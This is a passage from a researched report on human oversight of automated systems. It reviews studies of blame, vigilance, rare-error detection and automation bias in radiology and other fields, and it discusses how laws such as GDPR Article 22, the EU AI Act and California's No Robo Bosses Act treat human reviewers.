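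A later version of the experiment suggests that this penalty is shrinking, or was never so large. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, ran it in 2023 and 2024 and got scores of 5.45 and 5.03 from American laypeople. They also recruited 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors gave 6.03 and 5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, neither group saw a meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting its advice. The doctor clearly fared worse only when overruling an AI that had recommended standard care.

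None of these malpractice experiments had participants divide responsibility between the doctor and the company that made the AI. They show what makes a doctor look negligent, but that is not enough to judge whether the doctor is a moral crumple zone.

### How responsible does the overseer feel?

The overseer's own view may differ from a juror's or a newspaper reader's. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out options it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever participants did. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

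People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

Faas and colleagues welcome this result because it suggests designers could remove bad options without weakening the overseer's sense of responsibility. But the participants with two or more options could not have prevented the final crash either. If choosing between two useless buttons makes people feel responsible, an organisation could produce that feeling without giving them real control. The researchers themselves warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their participants were also novices in a simulation with nothing at stake, so professional operators might react differently.

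The AI's support made participants' decisions more accurate only when it left them a single option. Participants contributed very little in that condition, which makes it harder to say what purpose they served.

### Does blame keep operators careful?

One defence of blaming operators is that it makes them more attentive. The driver of an automated car has more reason not to pick up a phone if they expect to be prosecuted after a crash. If the law excused all operators whom automation had made complacent, they would have less reason to stay alert. Liability might also encourage useful habits, such as reading a scan twice.

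The reply is that blame can improve only what a person controls. Beckers and colleagues argue that a driver's responsibility should match their ability to control the car, and should shift towards the manufacturer as automation reduces that ability. The threat of punishment may stop Robyn from reading the news, but it is much less likely to stop Robyn's mind from wandering after an uneventful hour.

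For blame to deter carelessness, it also has to depend on how careful people were. In the Robyn experiment, distraction added only about 10 points out of 100 to the driver's responsibility. If attentive drivers get nearly as much blame as distracted ones, attention does not protect them much. (Courts can look at conduct more closely than these volunteers did.)

Blame can also lead operators to protect themselves instead of preventing harm. Awad and Levine suggest that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistake, so that people will blame the machine if they crash. A radiologist who defers to a doubtful alert protects herself in a similar way.

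Awad and Levine point out that before the 1960s American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to the people in their cars, because drivers took the blame for crashes. Carmakers made their cars safer in a crash only after the law required it. Awad and Levine argue that juries could again put too little pressure on manufacturers, and that federal safety standards may be needed.

None of these experiments measured whether people who expect blame supervise a machine better. Blame probably discourages deliberate neglect, such as watching a video at the wheel. That is a reason to hold a negligent operator responsible for the neglect, but not to excuse a company that could have built a safer system, since a court can hold both responsible.

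### How far does the evidence go?

There is fairly good evidence that people reading vignettes blame the operator more than the machine in one situation, a car crash in which both failed. Even then, the effect may be small among the general public. Beckers and colleagues come closest to showing that people blame operators too much, but their conclusion holds only if responsibility should depend on ability.

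The mock jurors' answers show that an AI's output can change how negligent people judge the same mistake to be. However, they answered a survey individually, while real jurors deliberate together and, as Tobia and colleagues note, would hear experts from both sides.

We can't infer from these experiments how often real courts blame operators unfairly, because court outcomes also depend on whom prosecutors charge and whom families sue.

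## Can a person monitoring a reliable system catch its rare errors?

A person who monitors a reliable system usually catches some of its errors but may miss a large share of them, partly because they are rare. Radiologists at an American hospital missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had added to their ordinary work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the images showed cancer. Boredom, fading skill and deference to the machine can cause people to miss more errors. People monitor best when they have information that the machine lacks.

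### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of the problem in 1983. *Ironies of Automation* deals mainly with industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider its operator unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they understand well enough. The operator has to do the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. A more advanced system may therefore depend more on its operator.

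Bainbridge thought that an operator asked to monitor an automatic system had been given "an impossible task". A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, so the operator can't confirm in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it isn't clear why that judgement should be good enough to check the result.

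Bainbridge's argument is too strong for some kinds of work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A nurse who could not calculate a course of chemotherapy may still notice an adult's dose on a child's chart. The argument is most convincing when checking takes the same judgement as doing the work.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields in which technology plays a critical role and concluded that automation had become faster and more reliable but that her ironies remained.

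### Attention, awareness and skill

Bainbridge's first practical worry was vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Citing Mackworth's experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that alarms have to do this monitoring, though somebody must then notice when an alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

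An operator who is paying attention may still not know enough about what is going on. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time, and neither did the crew of Flight 447 when their autopilot disconnected.

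*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser. It reports that programmers who supervise coding agents become less familiar with the code they have to review, and may assume an agent will follow its plan. It is a position paper based on other people's research, and it doesn't measure how many errors these programmers miss.

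Skill also fades without practice. An expert operator who spends years monitoring may become an inexperienced one, and will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out possible polyps. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

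A fall of six points is large enough to matter, but the study was not randomized, and the mix of patients or the workload may have changed at the same time. The study also covered only about three months on either side of the change, which seems short for a trained skill to decay. The doctors may instead have got used to having the AI look for them. In either case, the study measured how well they worked without the AI, not how well they caught its mistakes.

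### Why people miss rare targets

People miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The share of items that contain a target, or an error, is called the base rate. In North American breast screening, it is about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

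Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to professionals at work. They gave 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, fictitious names and added them over nine months to the normal workload of 14 radiologists with 5 to 30 years' experience. The cancers were planted errors, which are known faults that researchers insert to see whether a reviewer notices. The researchers added the mammograms slowly enough that the base rate of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test.

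Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session of about three hours, and the miss rate fell from 30% in the clinic to 12%. The cancers missed in the clinic were mostly visible on the mammograms. Of the 15, all six radiologists found seven in the laboratory, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that calling a healthy woman back would have no consequences, so they may have been more willing to report a doubtful spot. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. They could not have run the ideal experiment, with a high cancer rate in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients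 had cancer.

The effect may be even stronger for particular kinds of target. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted items only 27% of the time when those items appeared in fewer than 0.15% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1%. A reviewer might encounter errors fairly regularly but rarely encounter the kind that matters most.

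*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have also found the effect in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices. It suggests this may be because the task was fairly easy, with few errors overall. That would make sense, because a reviewer who can't mistake the target for anything else has no borderline cases to decide.

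### A worked example with 10,000 actions

Signal detection theory describes yes-or-no judgements with two quantities, sensitivity and criterion. In this model, every action a reviewer examines produces an impression of danger, which can be weak or strong. The strengths of these impressions form one bell curve for harmless actions and another, further up the scale, for dangerous ones. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The criterion is the point on the scale above which the reviewer objects, so a lower criterion means they object more readily.

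Two observable rates determine sensitivity. One is the catch rate and the other is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly stops:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If d′ is fixed, a reviewer who lowers the criterion catches more errors but always raises more false alarms too.

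Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 examines 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The table compares a neutral criterion, halfway between the two peaks, with one strict enough to lower the false-alarm rate to 1%.

| Criterion | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84% | about 8 of 10 | about 1,585 | 1 in 190 |
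| 1% false alarms | 37% | about 4 of 10 | about 100 | 1 in 28 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones in both rows. With the neutral criterion, almost every objection is a mistake, and the reviewer delays about one in six harmless actions. With the stricter criterion, the reviewer raises few enough false alarms to make the work bearable, but misses most of the dangerous actions.

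When dangerous actions are rare, a sensible reviewer moves towards the stricter criterion. Before the reviewer looks, the odds are 999 to 1 that an action is harmless. Our stricter reviewer starts to object when the evidence is 14 times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one. Even then, the odds are about 70 to 1 that the action is harmless, so objecting makes sense only if missing a dangerous action is at least 70 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. The neutral criterion makes sense only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad.

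A reviewer who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible would do best to approve everything unseen. That produces 10 mistakes in 10,000 cases, whereas careful review with a neutral criterion produces nearly 1,600. An organisation might reasonably accept 1,585 delays to prevent eight disasters, but the reviewer experiences the delays every day and may never hear about the disasters that review prevented.

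The reviewer would need a d′ of about 3.3 to catch 84% of the dangerous actions with only 1% false alarms. The formula gives the radiologists a d′ of roughly 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, both below the 2 assumed here. Their test set was probably harder than average, because it included some cancers that earlier readers had overlooked. Other tasks will differ, and a command that deletes a company's database may be much easier to recognise.

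### Do reviewers stop seeing, or stop objecting?

Reviewers may miss more targets when targets are rare because they become worse at distinguishing them from non-targets, or because they require more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations by pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards answering "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their sensitivity (their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

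The true shift may be smaller. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include. The shift was also larger when researchers told participants after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues point out that many workplaces give no such feedback, so laboratory studies that do may exaggerate the problem. On the other hand, the meta-analysis mostly compared base rates of 2% to 5% with rates of around 50%. Few of its studies tested rates below 1%, where a lot of safety work takes place.

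A newer experiment offers a different explanation, mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of searches for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

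This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis. If people miss targets because their minds are elsewhere, we'd expect their sensitivity to fall, but it did not over 62 comparisons. Both things may happen, with boredom mattering more in long online sessions without feedback. Dewis and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of what they had been thinking during a dull task with nothing at stake.

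The two explanations differ on whether more effort would help. Concentrating could help someone whose mind has wandered, but someone who has reasonably learned that alarms are nearly always false could concentrate perfectly and still let most of the dangerous items through.

### When the machine suggests an answer

Reviewers often see the machine's answer while checking for errors, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

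In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that was presented as an AI's but had been written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists put in the correct category.

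| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The right-hand column isn't necessarily a catch rate for missed cancers, since a wrong category on a scale is not always a missed cancer. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many the radiologists would have classified correctly without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures don't transfer directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

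A later British study of a real AI product, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), had ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less actively with the AI.

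The readers missed cancers they had found without the AI, which is a bigger problem than failing to catch its errors. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included a large share of AI errors. Everyone also read the cases without AI first, so something else could have changed between the rounds, although seeing the same cases again should normally help. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which describes the published version as a pilot study, the team urged caution in interpreting the results.

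How often people give in varies a lot with the setting:

- Readers in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong AI advice on mammograms in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.
- Clinicians accepted an automated reading of a heart trace that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, according to *Black Box Warning*. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs.

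In both settings the professionals rejected most of the wrong advice. A reviewer who stops two-thirds or three-quarters of a system's errors is a useful safeguard, though not one to rely on alone when a single error could be catastrophic.

Language models' fluent, assured prose may also sound more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. There is some evidence that doctors accept these models' mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy and the others scored 85%, even though all the doctors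 had taken a course on using AI. The trial was small and used invented cases, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

Some errors are visible only across many cases. A reviewer who sees one rejected applicant at a time has little chance of noticing that an AI system rejects too many women. *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants also said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some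 may not have been trying to correct for bias.

### When does human review add value?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision tasks, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text.

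Who was better to begin with made a big difference. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments:

- **Classifying pictures of birds:** people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%.
- **Spotting fake hotel reviews:** people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they managed only 69%.

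The people looking at birds knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. Those reading hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so when they overruled the AI they often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Even experts sometimes overrule a machine that is right. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined screening in which an AI reads each mammogram first and a person reads it second. In 1,760 readings, the second reader missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had correctly flagged. A review requirement that lets people overrule the machine will always introduce some errors of this kind, which we have to weigh against the machine errors that people catch.

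However, average accuracy is the wrong measure of a safeguard. A reviewer who wrongly overrules an AI on several trivial matters but stops one fatal mistake lowers average accuracy, yet may still be worth employing. Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance on ordinary tasks, so their result doesn't show how often people prevent rare disasters.

People also seem to be better at rejecting the machine's false alarms than at noticing its omissions. In the British mammogram study, readers working alone correctly cleared 21% of the healthy cases that the AI had flagged. With the AI's help, they cleared 39%, though they still called back most of these healthy women. A flag gives the reader a spot to inspect and dismiss, while a missed cancer leaves the image unmarked. But with the AI's help, the readers also reported fewer of the cancers it had missed, so they may simply have become less willing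 to call anyone back.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating people mainly as a source of error. It argues that variation in how people work is indispensable, because few of the usual safety measures would succeed without people adapting them to circumstances. This is a fair criticism of experiments that give everyone the same image and the same two buttons, since an operator in a real plant can telephone a colleague or notice an odd smell. The argument applies less well to jobs that leave little room to improvise, such as that of a clerk who confirms a decision every twenty seconds.

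### What laboratory tasks leave out

Volunteers in these experiments know that their mistakes won't kill anyone. Real stakes might make reviewers more careful, but they didn't obviously help the radiologists, who missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

Most experiments also last no more than a few hours, while a reviewer may work with the same system for years. In that time, reviewers could learn where the system tends to fail, but they also learn that it is nearly always right. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research, people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and then failed to notice even obvious errors.

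The systems used in experiments also make errors unusually often. The supposed AI was wrong in 12 of the 40 main cases in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and the real one in 28 of the 60 cases that Taib and colleagues selected. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but a system that failed so often would soon lose its users' trust. If professionals deferred to these systems, they may defer even more to one that fails once in a thousand cases. We can't be sure, because testing it would take many thousands of cases per person.

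Organisational pressure is probably the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Spatola argues that scarce time, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for an official to accept the system's output. A volunteer who raises 1,585 false alarms only lowers a score, but an employee who holds up 1,585 harmless actions to stop eight dangerous ones will have to explain the delays to a manager, and may not be able to prove that the eight would have done any harm.

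## What do laws ask of a human reviewer?

Laws on automated decisions usually require an organisation to involve a person, but they seldom require evidence that the person catches errors. EU data protection law restricts decisions in which no human takes part. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring organisations to give reviewers the training and authority to overrule a system, but these duties will not apply before December 2027. If a reviewer approves a bad decision, these laws mostly hold the organisation responsible, but only if it broke the rules on how to review.

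### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

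The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and claim that a human had decided. Regulators have tried to prevent this through guidance. According to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), European data protection authorities want human involvement to be more than "a token gesture", and the UK regulator does not count a decision as having human involvement if somebody has merely "rubber-stamped" it. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Under these, a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement".

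The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole with *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the woman, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

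Lawyers have often read Article 22 as excluding software that only supports a human decision, as the University of Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem* does. After SCHUFA, that reading can't be right where a score practically determines the decision. The judgment also shifts responsibility away from the employee who acts on the score and towards the company that built the scoring system. But it leaves open how heavily a decision must rely on a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 60% of applicants with low scores could plausibly argue that its staff still decide.

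### What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. It assigns some duties to the provider, which develops the system, and others to the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

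- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. The bank clerk from the first section would probably not have enough support to meet the first requirement.

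A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on street cameras to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%, but the figure could be close to 30% if they are fooled by the same resemblances. The Act lets EU or national law waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum when the check would be disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

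Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. There is therefore no record yet of how regulators enforce Articles 14 and 26.

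### Can a law make people aware of a bias?

The AI Act is unusual among statutes in naming a psychological bias, automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what the Act achieves by naming it and doubt that regulators will find the duty concerning awareness of the bias easy to enforce.

Part of the difficulty is that awareness is a state of mind, which is hard to prove, and a provider can point to a warning in the manual as evidence that it encouraged awareness. A regulator also can't easily detect automation bias from a single case, because a reviewer who approves a wrong output may have studied it carefully and made the same mistake independently. The bias is easier to see when researchers compare many decisions made with and without the machine's suggestion, as in the mammogram studies.

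Laux and Ruschemeier describe the law's division of responsibility as asymmetric, because the provider must enable awareness of automation bias although the bias also depends on the context in which people use the system. A software company cannot control whether a deployer gives its reviewers too many cases. Article 26 requires deployers to support their reviewers, which may address some of these problems, but it does not mention automation bias.

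Even a reviewer who is fully aware of automation bias may remain biased. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly, and suggest that its accompanying technical standards draw on current research into how people work with AI. A standard could, for instance, require a provider to measure how often reviewers accept planted errors. An inspector could check that figure, whereas no one can check a reviewer's awareness.

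### Recent American laws

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

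Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on a system's output must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and must name someone the worker can contact. On request, it must describe the worker's data that the system used.

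This is more specific than Article 22, but it has two weaknesses. First, the reviewer may corroborate a decision using the same data that produced it. If a system recommends firing a delivery driver for slow deliveries, a manager who rereads the delivery times will find that they were slow, and may never learn that the driver had the hardest route. Second, although personnel files and witness interviews also count as corroboration, the employer can choose which evidence to use.

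The statute also does not define "primarily relies", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. An employer could try to avoid the corroboration duty by arguing that the system was only one factor among several. The law makes this somewhat harder, because the employer bears the burden of proof once somebody shows that it used an automated system.

Other American rules take a similar approach. Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. Spatola lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building human review into their frameworks for government AI.

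### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He sorted them into three groups.

| What the policy does | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR; Kenya's Data Protection Act |
| Emphasises human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
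| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The numbers do not show how common each approach is worldwide. Green found the documents through literature, news and targeted searches, and 10 of the 14 in the middle row concern controversial American tools that predict crime or child neglect.

None of the seven policies in the last row defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on it. Article 14 of the AI Act, which he studied when it was still a proposal, now has similar requirements.

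Green first concludes that people can't do what these policies require. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions doesn't affect a court or welfare office where a human already makes the final decision, and elsewhere a token reviewer may be enough to avoid it. Giving reviewers discretion doesn't help much if they reject good advice and accept bad advice. As for meaningful review, judges already have the authority to overrule risk scores, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

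The evidence in the previous section supports a weaker version of this claim, that nobody should assume a reviewer is effective without testing. Reviewers are unreliable, but in several studies they rejected most of the machine's wrong advice. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

His second conclusion is that the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable and moves accountability to the wrong people. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is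 no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and that if scores can change sentences, the court still had to decide whether the tool was accurate and fair enough for that purpose.

On accountability, Green describes what followed a wrongful arrest in Detroit based on a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and denied that the technology had failed. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the chief and the vendors were responsible for its being used at all. This is close to a moral crumple zone, and Green cites Elish.

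In these examples, officials use human review to defend an algorithm or explain away its failures, but that doesn't show they would have abandoned the algorithm if they couldn't have promised review. Detroit might have bought facial recognition anyway. Green's claim about legitimacy is plausible, but to establish it he would need to compare similar agencies with and without a review requirement.

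### Institutional oversight

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. He does not want the algorithms to run without human reviewers.

The agency would first check whether any safeguard could make the use acceptable. In Green's view, none could for facial recognition by police. The agency would then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm is reliable, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, humans should decide alone. In the mixed cases, humans decide by default, and the algorithm may assist only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

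Any plan for human review would also need supporting evidence. Green suggests laboratory experiments with ordinary people, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use the system. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring its use, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

The agency would then publish its justification and would need approval from the public or an elected body to go ahead. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could adapt the existing procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal and respond to public comments.

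This would shift attention from whether the reviewer was careless to whether the agency should have used the system at all. But a small welfare office may not be able to afford two rounds of experiments, and laboratory volunteers may behave differently from staff with a backlog. Democratic approval doesn't guarantee a good system, since a council may vote for a flawed but popular policing tool. The proposal would also require more evidence for algorithms than for existing human decisions, so an agency could keep biased officials while it waits for proof that an algorithm would do better.

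### What can a reviewer do besides catch errors?

One reply to Green is that he judges reviewers mostly on one job, catching errors. Of the nine purposes that Crootof and colleagues list, Article 14 mainly serves two, correcting the system and stopping it in an emergency. Article 22's right to contest a decision also serves to protect dignity and provide reasons, and a reviewer can do both even if they miss many errors.

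Suppose a man misses an appointment because he is in hospital with his daughter, and a welfare agency's software cuts off his benefits. The software applied the rule correctly, so a reviewer would find no error, but an official with discretion can listen to him and restore the payments. Green agrees that government decisions should respond to people's circumstances and that algorithms are badly suited to this, but he objects that reviewers may not use their discretion well. They can also show mercy unequally, and he cites evidence that some judges were harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

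Appeals also let the person affected supply facts that the machine never had, and people review best when they have such facts. But appeals protect only the people who make them. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for human intervention, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they get it.

This is a good defence of hearings and appeals, where someone has time to listen and power to change the result, but a much weaker defence of routine sign-off. The clerk with twenty seconds per refusal can't hear an appeal, show mercy or spot mistakes. A hospital that employs a reviewer to explain decisions to patients should not count that reviewer as protection against wrong doses.

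### Who is liable if the reviewer approves a bad decision?

The laws above place their duties on organisations and mostly require a process. A bad decision that was properly reviewed may therefore break none of them.

| Law | Who must comply | If the review was only a formality | If the review was genuine but mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that makes the decision, which after SCHUFA can be the scoring company | It may face a fine and owe compensation | Article 22 may not apply, so the person needs another legal ground |
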